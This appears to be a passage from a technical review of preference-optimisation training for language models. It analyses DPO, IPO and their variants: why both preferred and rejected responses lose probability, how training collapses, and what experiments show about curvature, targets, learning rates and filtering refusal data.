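A variant called SA-DPO makes the shift proportional to the difference in meaning between the two responses. It therefore requires a smaller margin between near-synonyms than a uniform shift does, but never a smaller one than plain DPO, which has no shift. In a test on 100 pairs of nearly identical responses, DPO ended with a margin of about 1.7 and SA-DPO with 6.3, even though SA-DPO is meant to avoid forcing such pairs apart. On UltraFeedback, Llama-3-8B ranked responses more accurately with SA-DPO than with DPO, scoring 79.0%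 versus 76.6% on dissimilar pairs and 73.4% versus 71.6% on similar ones.

### A reference policy that favours the rejected response

Contextual preference accuracy does not measure which response the policy makes more likely. Suppose the reference policy makes the rejected response 100 times as likely as the preferred one, raters choose the preferred response 90% of the time, and β = 1. DPO's population loss is lowest when the odds have shifted by a factor of 9 towards the preferred response. The minimiser therefore still makes the rejected response about 11 times as likely as the preferred one, although its contextual preference accuracy is 90%, the highest any policy can reach here. With β = 0.1, the odds would shift by a factor of 9^10, making the preferred response about 35 million times as likely as the rejected one.

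Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, build a general argument on such cases. Let δ_ref be the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one under the reference policy, and Δr the difference in their true rewards. They claim that DPO and RLHF optimise the same objective if and only if

δ_ref > −Δr/β

for every pair in the data. In the example δ_ref is −4.6 and −Δr/β is −2.2, so the condition fails.

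But KL-regularised RLHF has the same optimum. It reweights π_ref by e^(r/β), which here also multiplies the odds by 9 and leaves the rejected response ahead by 11 to 1. Yang and colleagues concede in an appendix that RLHF also prefers the rejected response in such cases, and call this the optimal trade-off between reward and the KL penalty. Their proof that DPO differs starts from the RLHF optimum, widens the gap slightly and observes that DPO's loss falls. The loss does fall if it counts only the winning label, but if one label in ten goes the other way, as the 90% preference implies, widening the gap beyond log 9 raises the loss. This step also doesn't use the condition on δ_ref, so it applies equally to a reference policy that favours the preferred response. It shows that the gap grows without limit when a pair has a single label.

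Their other objection, that DPO's gradient fades before the policy changes its preference, is stronger. In the example with β = 1, the weight on the pair falls from 0.5 at the start to about 0.01 by the time the two responses are equally likely. With β = 0.1, the weight is still 0.39 at that point.

For Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1, Yang and colleagues found that 45.5% of the pairs in their training data violate the condition. This percentage depends on the scale of the rewards. Their average Δr/β is 0.20, so the average reward difference is 0.02, which under the Bradley–Terry model gives the preferred response a 50.5% chance of winning. That seems far too weak for real preferences. A 75% chance would make Δr/β about 11, which is still small compared with the standard deviation of δ_ref, 47. Much of that spread may come from length, since longer responses usually have a lower total probability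 regardless of quality.

Their remedy, constrained preference optimisation, shares the abbreviation CPO with an older method but is different. It adds a reward for preferring the labelled winner to the RLHF objective, which leads to a DPO loss with the margin shifted by

γ[1/π_ref(y_w|x) + 1/π_ref(y_l|x)].

If the two responses in the example are the only possible ones, then under the formula γ = 0.024 is enough to make the preferred response more likely than the other. The formula can't be taken literally for whole texts, because a response with probability 10^−50 would produce a shift of around 10^50γ.

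In the experiments, the method helped most when the reference policy was bad. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the rejected responses from a fifth of the data and used the result as the reference. After preference training on the rest, DPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 17.2% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended instructions, and their method reached 27.6%. With the original reference model, the rates were 25.1% and 26.6%. Because the added term changes the objective, these results support aiming for something other than the KL-regularised optimum when the reference is poor, but they are not evidence that DPO misses that optimum.

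This helps to explain why methods such as DPO often improve preference accuracy only modestly, as Chen, Malladi and colleagues found in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024). Wills and colleagues cite that result and suggest that the influence of the reference model may be part of the reason. The figures from Yang and colleagues are consistent with this. If 45.5% of pairs violate their condition, even a policy that matched the KL-regularised optimum exactly would give the preferred response the higher probability in only 54.5% of pairs. A policy can therefore minimise the population loss perfectly and still have low preference accuracy.

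## Analyses of training: how both responses lose probability

We have to look at individual steps of gradient descent, not just theorems about minimisers, to explain how a run that starts at the reference policy ends up making both responses in a pair less likely.

### One step on one pair

Write g_w and g_l for the gradients of log π(y_w|x) and log π(y_l|x) with respect to the model's weights. A DPO step of size η on one pair changes the weights by ηβσ(−βh)(g_w − g_l). To first order, the two log-probabilities then change by

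Δ log π(y_w|x) ≈ ηβσ(−βh)(‖g_w‖² − g_w·g_l)

Δ log π(y_l|x) ≈ ηβσ(−βh)(g_w·g_l − ‖g_l‖²).

The gap grows in proportion to ‖g_w − g_l‖², which is never negative. But both responses lose probability whenever g_w·g_l is larger than ‖g_w‖² and smaller than ‖g_l‖². Suppose g_w has length 1, g_l has length 2 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6, so g_w·g_l is 1.2. Then for every 0.2 drop in the preferred response's log-probability, the rejected one's drops by 2.8, so the gap widens by 2.6.

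*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) calls this coupling gradient entanglement. It arises because both responses depend on the same weights and are usually fluent answers to the same prompt, so a change that makes one less likely tends to make the other less likely too. The softmax keeps the total probability at one, so the lost probability goes to responses outside the pair.

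The coupling can also make both responses more likely. When Yuan and colleagues trained on a dataset of summaries, both log-probabilities tended to rise in Mistral 7B and to fall in Llama-3 8B. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measured the gradients of a fine-tuned Llama 3-8B on test pairs from UltraFeedback. The product g_w·g_l was positive for 71.4% of pairs and smaller than ‖g_l‖² for 81.7%. On the remaining 18.3%, a small DPO step on the pair alone would make the rejected response more likely.

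The weight σ(−βh) multiplies both changes, so it affects their size but not their direction. IPO's step has the same form with a different weight, which turns negative once the gap exceeds its target. So the curvature of the loss, on which Agarwal and colleagues' theorem depends, doesn't determine whether the preferred response loses probability at a given step. But the loss does affect how far the gap widens. If the gradients in the example never changed, the preferred response would lose about a third of its probability by the time the gap reached 5, IPO's target at τ = 0.1. At a gap of 73, where Agarwal and colleagues' DPO run ended, it would be about 280 times less likely than at the start.

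### Pairs that differ by a few words

Pal and colleagues (2024) found that DPO lowers the probability of preferred responses when the two responses in each pair have a small edit distance, meaning a few changes turn one into the other. They proposed DPO-Positive, which adds a penalty when the preferred response's probability falls. Yuan and colleagues rework the result token by token, assuming that the two responses differ in a single token and that the model has trainable scores at each position.

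Before the differing token, the two gradients cancel, so the probabilities don't change. At the differing token, the preferred response gains probability. Both responses can lose probability on the tokens after it, which are the same in each response but follow different contexts. Suppose the next token has a probability of 0.9 after the preferred wording and 0.6 after the rejected wording. The upward push on its score is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 and the downward push is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so the token becomes less likely in both responses. In a longer shared ending, more tokens lose probability this way. The argument assumes that the shared ending is more predictable after the preferred wording, which is reasonable if the rejected wording is a mistake.

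To test this, Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small to label the sentiment of tweets. When the answers were the single words "Positive" and "Negative", the correct answer became more likely. When both answers continued with "sentiment", the correct one became less likely, and with "sentiment based on my judgement" its probability fell further. In both longer cases, the measured gradients satisfied the theory's condition for that probability to rise, so the theory predicted the wrong direction. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the first-order approximation was too loose.

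### Where the probability goes

*Unintentional Unalignment*, by Razin, Malladi and colleagues, gave the phenomenon its usual name, likelihood displacement. By their definition, it occurs when training lowers both the preference loss and the average log-probability of the preferred responses. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if those responses are much worse.

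Researchers had previously attributed the fall in probability to long responses, large datasets or limited model capacity. Razin and colleagues removed all three by training on one prompt at a time, with one-token answers. In each prompt, they asked the model whether it agreed with a statement. They first trained the models with supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers, then with DPO.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Preferred token's probability, start → lowest | Notable tokens that gained |
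|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes"; another form of "no" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah"; other forms of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never"; other forms of "sure" |

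The size of the drop in the preferred response's probability does not reliably indicate how harmful the drop is. Llama's "Yes" lost almost all its probability, but to tokens such as "yes" with different capitalisation or a leading space, so the model still agreed with the statement. Gemma's "No" lost only 0.21, but part of that went to "yes". The harm occurs when the preferred and dispreferred answers have similar meanings.

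The explanation lies in how the model scores tokens. It computes a vector from the prompt, called the hidden embedding, and takes its inner product with a fixed-length vector W_z for each token z. Training the model to prefer y_w to y_l moves the hidden embedding along W_w − W_l. The log-probability of token z then changes in proportion to W_z·(W_w − W_l), apart from a term common to all other tokens. If the tokens lie on a line from disagreement to agreement, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1, then preferring "No" to "Never" moves the embedding towards agreement, and "Yes" lies further in that direction. Song and colleagues' three-response example has the same geometry, except that the response at the far end was the best one.

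Yuan and colleagues prove the opposite for single tokens, where the preferred token always gains probability. They freeze the hidden embedding and train only the last layer, so the preferred token's log-probability changes in proportion to 1 − π(y_w) + π(y_l), which can't be negative. Razin and colleagues also let the hidden embedding move, which allows the preferred token's probability to fall. However, their model treats each hidden embedding as a free parameter, whereas in a real network the embeddings of different texts depend on shared weights. Their model also describes the change at one instant, not over a whole training run.

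### Similar pairs and lost refusals

For responses of several tokens, the analysis brings in the hidden embeddings along each response. Let H_w and H_l be their sums over the preferred and the rejected response. Razin and colleagues define the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score as

H_w·H_l − ‖H_w‖².

This score has the same form as the first-order change in the preferred response's probability, but with the sign reversed and embeddings in place of gradients, so a high score predicts a large fall in that probability.

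They sorted the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES score, took groups of 512 from five points in the ranking and trained a model on each. The preferred responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores, and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. Edit distance did not predict these losses, so Pal and colleagues' finding about near-identical pairs doesn't extend to ordinary ones. However, CHES partly measures length. Over 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings were positive for Llama-3-8B, so a longer rejected response tends to raise the score.

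Razin and colleagues' most worrying experiment used two models that already refused most unsafe requests in the SORRY-Bench benchmark. They sampled two responses to each request, marked refusals as better, and trained the models with DPO as the only objective. On the training prompts, Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The drops were similar on test prompts.

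For over 70% of the prompts, both sampled responses were refusals, and a general reward model had picked the better one. Those pairs contain no information about whether to refuse, and they resemble "No over Never". Training only on pairs of two refusals lowered the refusal rate, as did training only on pairs of two non-refusals. Keeping just the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected scores raised the refusal rate instead, and by more than adding a supervised term to the loss did. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but beyond that the refusal rate fell again.

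Since pairs of one refusal and one non-refusal tend to have low scores, the filter also selects the pairs whose labels matter most for safety. Its success is therefore good evidence for curating refusal data this way, but weaker evidence that similarity alone caused the damage. Razin and colleagues leave open whether filtering helps with general instruction-following. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues against discarding difficult pairs, and reports that a curriculum that keeps them beat DPO-Positive and DPO with a likelihood term on Llama-3-8B. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) also keeps ambiguous pairs, but uses them as comparison signals instead of applying a margin loss.

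Outside safety, displacement may often be harmless, since DPO has improved many models despite it. Measurements of displacement can also be misleading. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that the falls in probability are concentrated on outlier tokens. One token that goes from a probability of 0.1 to 0.00001 lowers a whole response's log-probability by 9.2, even if no other token changes. *ACPO* (2026) reports displacement in a model that handles images and text, where DPO brought the preferred response's implied reward down to about +2 and the rejected one's to −25. If that reward is the usual β log(π/π_ref), a value of +2 means that the preferred response was still likelier than under the reference policy. The fall was from a peak earlier in training, so it wouldn't meet Razin and colleagues' definition of displacement.

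### The squeezing effect

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) gives another account of where the probability goes. A gradient step that pushes down one token lowers that token's logit and raises the logits of all the others, each in proportion to its own current probability, so the most likely of them gets the largest increase.

Suppose that four tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and a step of size 1 in the logits pushes down the last. The new probabilities are about 0.80, 0.14, 0.06 and 0.002. The rejected token lost less than 0.01, but the two middle tokens lost nearly 0.1 between them, all of it to the most likely token. If the step had pushed down the most likely token instead, the other three would all have gained probability. So the effect is worst when the rejected response is already unlikely, as it often is when another model or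 a person wrote it.

Ren and Sutherland prove that the rejected token's probability falls and that the most likely other token's probability rises, but they describe what happens to the remaining tokens only as a trend. Their proof also covers only the downward push on the rejected token. If both responses are single tokens after the same prompt, the upward push on the preferred token cancels the boosts that the downward push gives the other tokens, so only the preferred and rejected tokens' logits change. Squeezing therefore occurs in DPO only when the two pushes act in different contexts, as they do once the responses have diverged.

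Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs and tracked many kinds of response, including paraphrases and answers to other prompts. All of them became less likely during DPO. To find where the probability went, they stepped through the preferred response token by token and recorded the log-probability of the most likely next token at each point. The sum of these log-probabilities rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs, so the model's predictions became much more peaked, which Ren and Sutherland suggest could explain repetitive output. The sum is not the probability of any text that the model would write, because the context at each point comes from the preferred response.

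They address this by running supervised fine-tuning on both responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones are no longer unlikely. After four epochs of DPO, ChatGPT preferred this model's answers to the baseline's 69% of the time, and Claude 3 preferred them 60% of the time. Before DPO, the figure was 47% for both judges.

Later work mostly refines this picture. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) traces squeezing in vision-language models to "easy negatives", rejected responses to which the model already assigns low probability. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the framework to GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that trains on fresh samples, and derives a score for spotting harmful tokens before an update. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* attributes squeezing to directions of high curvature,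 along which downward pushes make errors grow quickly. This need not conflict with Agarwal and colleagues, who blame low curvature, because they differentiate the loss with respect to the gap between two responses, while this analysis works with the logits.

### Changing the balance of the two pushes

If the trouble is that the downward push drags the preferred response along, one can weaken that push. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, write the update for a wide range of losses as d_w g_w − d_l g_l, where the loss determines only the two numbers d_w and d_l. When the gradients have a positive cosine ρ, the preferred response holds or gains and the rejected one holds or falls exactly when

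ρ‖g_l‖/‖g_w‖ ≤ d_w/d_l ≤ (1/ρ)‖g_l‖/‖g_w‖.

In the example with gradient lengths of 1 and 2 and a cosine of 0.6, the ratio d_w/d_l must lie between 1.2 and 3.3. DPO and IPO fix it at 1, which is too low. As the cosine ρ approaches 1, the range shrinks to a point, so hardly any ratio works when the gradients point in nearly the same direction.

DPO-Shift multiplies the rejected response's log-ratio by a factor f between 0 and 1, which makes the ratio 1/f. Yang, Jiang and colleagues prove that if the two responses' gradients overlap on average, one training step then raises the preferred response's log-probability more than a DPO step would, and the extra increase is proportional to 1 − f. But the model separates the pairs less well, so they recommend keeping f close to 1. In the example, f must be below 0.83 to stop the preferred response from losing probability, and f = 0.9 would only slow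 the loss.

Chen, Wu and colleagues instead rescale the two gradients during training to keep the ratio near ‖g_l‖/‖g_w‖, the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale. Yuan and colleagues had proposed the same balance in 2024. After one epoch of DPO on Qwen2.5-7B, rescaling raised the average over six benchmarks from 44.8 to 45.3. On Mistral-7B it raised the average from 24.3 to 36.4, but that gain is hard to interpret. Without rescaling, the model scored 22.7% on ARC, which is below chance for a set of mostly four-choice science questions. A general collapse should also have ruined its score on the mathematics problems of GSM8K, but it scored 37.6% there, almost the same as the rescaled model's 38.2%.

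Gradient gating applies the correction only where squeezing is expected. *Gradient-Gated DPO* multiplies the rejected log-ratio by

g = σ(50(s − 0.1)),

where s is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the rejected response's tokens. At s = 0.2 the gate is almost fully open, with g = 0.99. At s = 0.05 it has fallen to 0.08. The paper compares several methods on Pythia-410M, trained on 5,000 pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness. The table gives changes in log-probability since supervised fine-tuning.

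| Method | Gap | Preferred responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| DPO after fine-tuning on both responses | +8.9 | −12.2 | −20.3 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.8 | −10.6 | −25.1 |
| IPO | +8.5 | −1.0 | −7.8 |
| Gated DPO | +8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |

Three of the methods reach a gap of 8.5 to 8.9, but the change in the preferred responses' log-probability ranges from −12.2 to +1.2, which shows underdetermination in a real training run. IPO's finite target accounts for most of the improvement over DPO, even though IPO balances the two pushes exactly as DPO does. If the damage grew in proportion to the gap, DPO's result would imply a fall of about 7 at IPO's gap, but the actual fall was 1. This is consistent with most of the harm coming late, when the rejected responses have become very unlikely. Ren and Sutherland's remedy, fine-tuning on both responses, protected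 unrelated responses somewhat but did not protect the preferred ones.

### From one step to a whole run

Predicting a whole run means adding up many steps, which usually requires a much simpler model. Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, reduce each prompt to two responses and assume gradient flow. DPO's gap then grows logarithmically, as in the earlier two-logit example, or settles at a finite value if some labels are wrong. IPO's gap approaches its target exponentially, and wrong labels don't change the rate.

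They compared these curves with training runs on five families of language models. They fitted one constant to the runs with clean labels and, without changing it, predicted the runs with noisy labels to within about 8%. So the logarithmic growth also occurs outside toy models. However, the fitted constant absorbs the effects that pairs have on each other. A well-ranked pair has almost no weight of its own, but its responses keep moving as the model trains on harder pairs, and its gap can even shrink.

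The two-response model can't represent displacement because its two probabilities add up to one, so the preferred response must gain probability when the gap widens. The model predicts how fast the loss widens the gap, while the analyses of single steps indicate where the probability goes. Neither yet predicts both for a language model over a full training run.

### Repeated rounds of training

Developers often train in rounds, collecting new comparisons from the latest policy and sometimes making that policy the new reference. Chen, He and colleagues study this loop for IPO. In their model, a share λ of the sampled responses comes from the current policy π_t and the rest from a fixed distribution. The reference for the next round is proportional to π_t^α π_ref^(1−α), so α = 0 keeps the original reference and α = 1 replaces it with π_t. Each round ends exactly at IPO's unique minimiser.

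If preferences form a cycle, the policy may never settle. Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability ½ + a, and that the original reference and the fixed sampling distribution are uniform. The uniform policy is a fixed point, but nearby policies oscillate around it without converging if

α² + a²λ²/(3τ²) > 1.

For a 90% cycle with fully on-policy sampling and a fixed reference, this happens whenever τ is below about 0.23. At τ = 0.1, cutting the on-policy share to 40% restores stability near the fixed point. With a fully refreshed reference, any on-policy sampling makes the policy oscillate at every τ. Chen, He and colleagues also prove that the policy converges from any starting point, for any preferences, if α and λ/τ are small enough.

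When preferences follow a consistent ranking, the risk is that probability concentrates on the top-ranked response. Take two responses that start out equally likely, one of which wins 60% of comparisons, with τ = 0.1. Each round adds 1 to the log-odds in favour of the winner. If the reference stays fixed, the additions don't accumulate and the winner's probability stays at 73%. If each policy becomes the next reference, as in the collapse mentioned earlier, the probability reaches 99.3% after five rounds. Partial anchoring limits the log-odds, but at α = 0.9 the limit is 10, which is a probability of 99.995%.

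In this kind of collapse, the policy concentrates on the response that raters like best, so it loses variety but not necessarily quality. This differs from the collapse in Agarwal and colleagues' summarisation run.

Chen, He and colleagues tested the theory by deriving preferences among four responses from ratings in the HelpSteer dataset, then applying the update formula up to 3,000 times. Stronger feedback produced larger oscillations in the 118 cyclic cases and more extreme policies in the 4,924 consistently ranked ones. They compared each pair of responses on a randomly chosen quality, such as helpfulness or correctness, so some of the cycles may come from switching criteria rather than from the raters. The formula gives each round's minimiser directly, so the experiment involves no language-model training and leaves out the displacement that can occur within a round.

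## Experiments in which training improves and then collapses

Agarwal and colleagues kept training past the best point and kept judging what the model wrote, both of which are needed to see a collapse. They made the reference policy by fine-tuning T5-large, a language model with 770 million parameters, on the winning summaries in TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with pairs of summaries that people had compared. They then trained it on the pairs with the logistic loss and with the squared loss, running each loss once with the reference policy as the base and once without it (μ = 1). Each run lasted 20,000 steps of 32 pairs.

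The experiments used β values of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0. The logistic loss did best at 0.1. For the squared loss, the choice of β made no significant difference, and the results shown are for 0.5. At regular intervals, the language model Gemini 1.0 Ultra compared each version's summaries with the reference policy's.

| Loss | Base | Quality during training | Average gap at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | π_ref | peaks near step 2,000, then collapses | 73.2 |
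| Logistic | none | peaks near step 2,000, then collapses | 72.9 |
| Squared (IPO) | π_ref | peaks at a similar step, then holds | 4.7 |
| Squared | none | slightly lower than with π_ref, but also holds | 4.9 |

The log-likelihoods of the preferred and rejected responses fell in all four runs, mildly under the squared loss and sharply under the logistic loss. With the logistic loss, the rejected response's log-likelihood fell faster, so the training loss kept improving while the summaries got worse.

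Dropping the reference policy neither caused the collapse nor prevented it. When the judge compared DPO directly with the logistic version that has no reference policy, it slightly preferred the reference-free version at first. After about step 5,000 it strongly preferred DPO, but by then both versions were producing bad summaries.

TL;DR has about 93,000 training pairs, so if Agarwal and colleagues used all of them, 20,000 steps amount to almost seven passes through the data. Quality peaked before the end of the first pass and fell steeply during the second. Repeated pairs may have made the decline worse, but they can't explain why the model stopped improving. The peak also coincided with the end of the warm-up, the period in which the learning rate rises to its full value. At that point, the learning rates of the steps so far added up to about 5% of the total for the run. All four runs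 had the same schedule, so it doesn't explain why quality held up with the squared loss, but a lower learning rate might have delayed or prevented the collapse with the logistic loss.

The judge's instructions may have exaggerated the decline. They described a rater who "prefers very short and high quality summaries", and DPO often makes responses longer. A judge with these instructions would mark down longer summaries even if they were otherwise as good.

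### Curvature or a finite target

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the squared loss's success to its better curvature. The runs they show also differ in β, but the squared loss did about as well at β = 0.1, the value used in the logistic runs, so this difference matters less. We don't know how the logistic loss behaved over time at β = 0.5 or 1.0. It did worse overall at those values but may also have been more stable, since a larger β slows the growth of the gap late in training.

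The squared loss's finite target is a more serious confounder. At β = 0.5 the target is a gap of 2, and the loss pushes larger gaps back down, whereas the logistic loss keeps widening them with less and less force. Tang and colleagues count this weakening force as a form of regularisation, but an average gap of 73 suggests that its effect is weak.

A loss with constant positive curvature always has a lowest point, so no experiment could give a loss constant curvature without also giving it a finite target. But label smoothing can add a finite target without changing the curvature, because the term it adds to DPO's loss is linear in the margin. With β = 0.1 and ε = 0.38, the target is a gap of about 5, close to where the runs with the squared loss ended. Agarwal and colleagues didn't test whether DPO with this smoothing stays stable for 20,000 steps on TL;DR. If it did, the flatness of the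 logistic loss at large margins could be what ruins the model only if something first lets the gaps grow that large.

### Quality against distance from the reference policy

A larger study of the same task provides a partial test. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 TL;DR pairs. They used DPO, IPO and a version of SLiC that includes the reference policy, each with seven values of β. Every run made one pass through the data, about 720 steps of 128 pairs. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset.

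Under all three losses, the win rate first rose and then fell as the reverse KL from the reference policy increased. A smaller β let the policy move further. The runs that moved furthest were mostly at their best after a quarter of the pass, or about 23,000 pairs, and then got worse while the KL divergence went on rising. So a decline can set in before the model has seen any pair twice. (The warm-up in these runs ended at step 150, so here too quality peaked soon after the learning rate reached its full value. With four intermediate checkpoints per run, the timing is only rough.)

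Rafailov and colleagues fitted the win rates with a formula that earlier researchers had found for ordinary RLHF,

R(d) = d(a − b log d), where d = √KL(π‖π_ref).

The curve rises from zero, peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and then falls. Its error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d did about as well. The data therefore support a rise followed by a fall more than they support this particular formula.

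In the versions that Rafailov and colleagues used, IPO aims for a gap of 1/β, and SLiC stops pushing on a pair once its gap reaches 1/β. SLiC performed much like DPO, while IPO deteriorated less and generally ended at a lower KL divergence for the same β. IPO pulls back a gap that has overshot, whereas SLiC leaves it wherever updates on other pairs have pushed it. This suggests that a finite stopping point isn't enough and that the pull back towards the target matters. A loss doesn't need constant curvature to have this pull. The comparison is imperfect because the two losses also differ below the target, where SLiC pushes with constant force and IPO's push weakens as the gap approaches the target.

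Model size also affected how quickly performance declined. The 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher KL divergences under the same settings and began to deteriorate almost immediately under every loss, including IPO. The 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. T5-large is smaller than any of the Pythia models in the study, so its collapse may have been unusually severe.

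A toy experiment in the same paper shows that IPO's target does not fix the probabilities of individual sequences. A small recurrent network chose among three actions three times in a row, giving 27 possible sequences. After fine-tuning it on three of these, Rafailov and colleagues trained it on a single preference between two of them. Under DPO, IPO and SLiC, a substantial share of the probability moved to a few sequences outside the data. In the IPO and SLiC runs, the sequences in the preference pair could lose much of their probability. Repeated DPO runs with the same settings moved different amounts of probability, as one would expect when the loss has many minimisers.

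Within each model size, neither the loss nor the accuracy with which the policy's implied reward ranked the pairs had a clear relationship with the win rate. So in the range these runs covered, getting closer to the minimum of the loss did not reliably improve the policy. A developer who watched only these two training statistics would not have noticed the decline.

### When falling likelihoods are a warning

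The likelihood of the preferred responses looks like a better signal, but some decline in it is normal. If the reference policy has learned from the preferred responses, they resemble its own samples. The average of log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] is then close to −KL(π_ref‖π), which can't be positive, so almost any movement away from the reference policy lowers it. When Rafailov and colleagues plotted win rates against the square root of this decline, they found the same hump, with quality improving as the likelihood first fell and deteriorating only later. Agarwal and colleagues had also fine-tuned their reference policy on winning summaries, which may be why the squared loss could lower the likelihoods slightly without harming the summaries.

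In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) looked for the point at which the decline becomes harmful. They trained 7- and 35-billion-parameter versions of Cohere's Command R on UltraFeedback and a proprietary set of over 100,000 pairs, with at most one pass over the data per run. They tested DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, each with six settings. A reward model then compared the trained models' answers to 433 prompts with those of other models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo.

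The best policies gave the preferred responses a middling likelihood, not the highest, and did not have the widest gaps between the likelihoods of preferred and rejected responses. In the 7-billion-parameter runs on UltraFeedback, wide gaps coincided with a loss of quality after about 1,000 steps, roughly halfway through the data, with both DPO and IPO. Longer answers don't seem to explain the link between likelihood and quality, since Shi and colleagues found no significant correlation between answer length and the likelihood of preferred responses.

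IPO's decline here is evidence that constant curvature is not enough to protect a model. When τ is small, IPO's target gap is large, and the target offers no protection if a run reaches a harmful gap first.

The best stopping point also depends on what is measured. Lower likelihoods went with more varied answers and, early in training, with better ones. But on two sets of factual questions, models with higher likelihoods for the preferred responses scored better. A run can therefore be improving at open-ended requests while already getting worse at factual questions.

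Shi and colleagues propose monitoring the entropy of the ten most likely next tokens, which is high when the ten are about equally likely and low when one dominates. In the DPO and IPO runs, this entropy rose at first and then fell, and the turning point often coincided with the peak in quality. They attribute the rise to the preferred response's tokens becoming less dominant, and the fall to other tokens becoming dominant instead. This fits the squeezing effect that Ren and Sutherland described, in which probability concentrates on a few tokens that were already likely.

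The hinge runs deteriorated in the opposite way. Entropy kept rising, but the ten tokens' combined probability fell, so the model picked unlikely tokens more often. Shi and colleagues warn that this can make a model switch languages in the middle of an answer. Their hinge loss also had no reference policy in its pairwise part, averaged the log-likelihood over tokens and included an extra term for the preferred response, so the hinge alone may not explain the difference. They suggest stopping a run when the entropy or the combined probability drops too far. The experiments show that these signals accompany a decline, but not how well a stopping rule based on them would work.

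### The amount of training and the shape of the loss

Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, argue instead that a late decline comes from training far past the optimum, not from the shape of the loss.

After training on synthetic text about 265 articles, Llama-3-8B-Instruct correctly answered 56.2% of multiple-choice questions about the articles from memory. It was then trained on 52,582 preference pairs, mixed with general-purpose ones. In each pair, the preferred response was a reference answer written by another model, and the rejected response was Llama's own answer. About two thirds of the rejected answers were factually correct, so DPO often trained the model against correct answers. The paper's method, SD-DPO, reverses the label on those pairs and weights them so that differences in style cancel out.

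The table gives accuracy in per cent at the best checkpoint and at the end of one pass. KTO is a loss that treats each response separately as good or bad, and SamPO is a version of DPO that counts the same number of tokens from both responses.

| Method | Learning rate (× 10^−7) | Best | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 10 | 52.8 | 47.0 |
| DPO | 5 | 56.0 | 54.6 |
| DPO | 2.5 | 56.5 | 56.3 |
| SD-DPO | 10 | 56.6 | 50.6 |
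| SD-DPO | 5 | 59.2 | 58.0 |
| SD-DPO | 2.5 | 58.0 | 57.2 |
| IPO | 5 | 55.7 | 46.0 |
| KTO | 5 | 56.1 | 54.5 |
| SamPO | 5 | 57.3 | 57.3 |

Cutting the learning rate to a quarter reduced DPO's late decline from 5.8 points to 0.3, with the same loss, data and β of 0.1. DPO therefore doesn't have to collapse within one pass. SD-DPO declined about as much as DPO at each of the two higher rates, although it trains on most pairs in the opposite direction.

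But the table doesn't support the claim that the loss is irrelevant. At a learning rate of 5 × 10^−7, IPO lost almost 10 points and DPO lost 1.4. By the end, only 55% of IPO's outputs contained an answer in a readable format, compared with 97% of DPO's. Agarwal and colleagues found the reverse, and the likely reason for the difference is how Yamamoto and Kawahara implemented IPO. They averaged log-likelihoods over the tokens of each response but left the target at 1/(2β), which is 5, so the gap per token had to reach 5. For two responses of 100 tokens each, that is a total gap of 500, nearly seven times the gap at which DPO's summaries had already collapsed. With a target this large, IPO's gradient stays large long after DPO's has become small.

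(They suggest that SamPO avoided a late decline because it corrects for length. IPO's averaging corrects for length too, so this can't be the whole explanation.)

Yamamoto and Kawahara also treat the learning rate and the number of steps as interchangeable, on the grounds that total movement depends on their product, but this doesn't fit their own results. DPO at 10^−6 after a quarter of the data has the same product as DPO at 2.5 × 10^−7 after all of it, yet the first has an accuracy of 52.8% and the second 56.3%. The difference is twice the standard deviation they found between random seeds for SD-DPO. Large steps seem to do more harm than total movement alone would explain. The choice of pairs matters as well. Keeping only the third of pairs whose rejected answers were judged wrong made the run much shorter, yet DPO at 10^−6 still fell from 55.3% to 48.8%.

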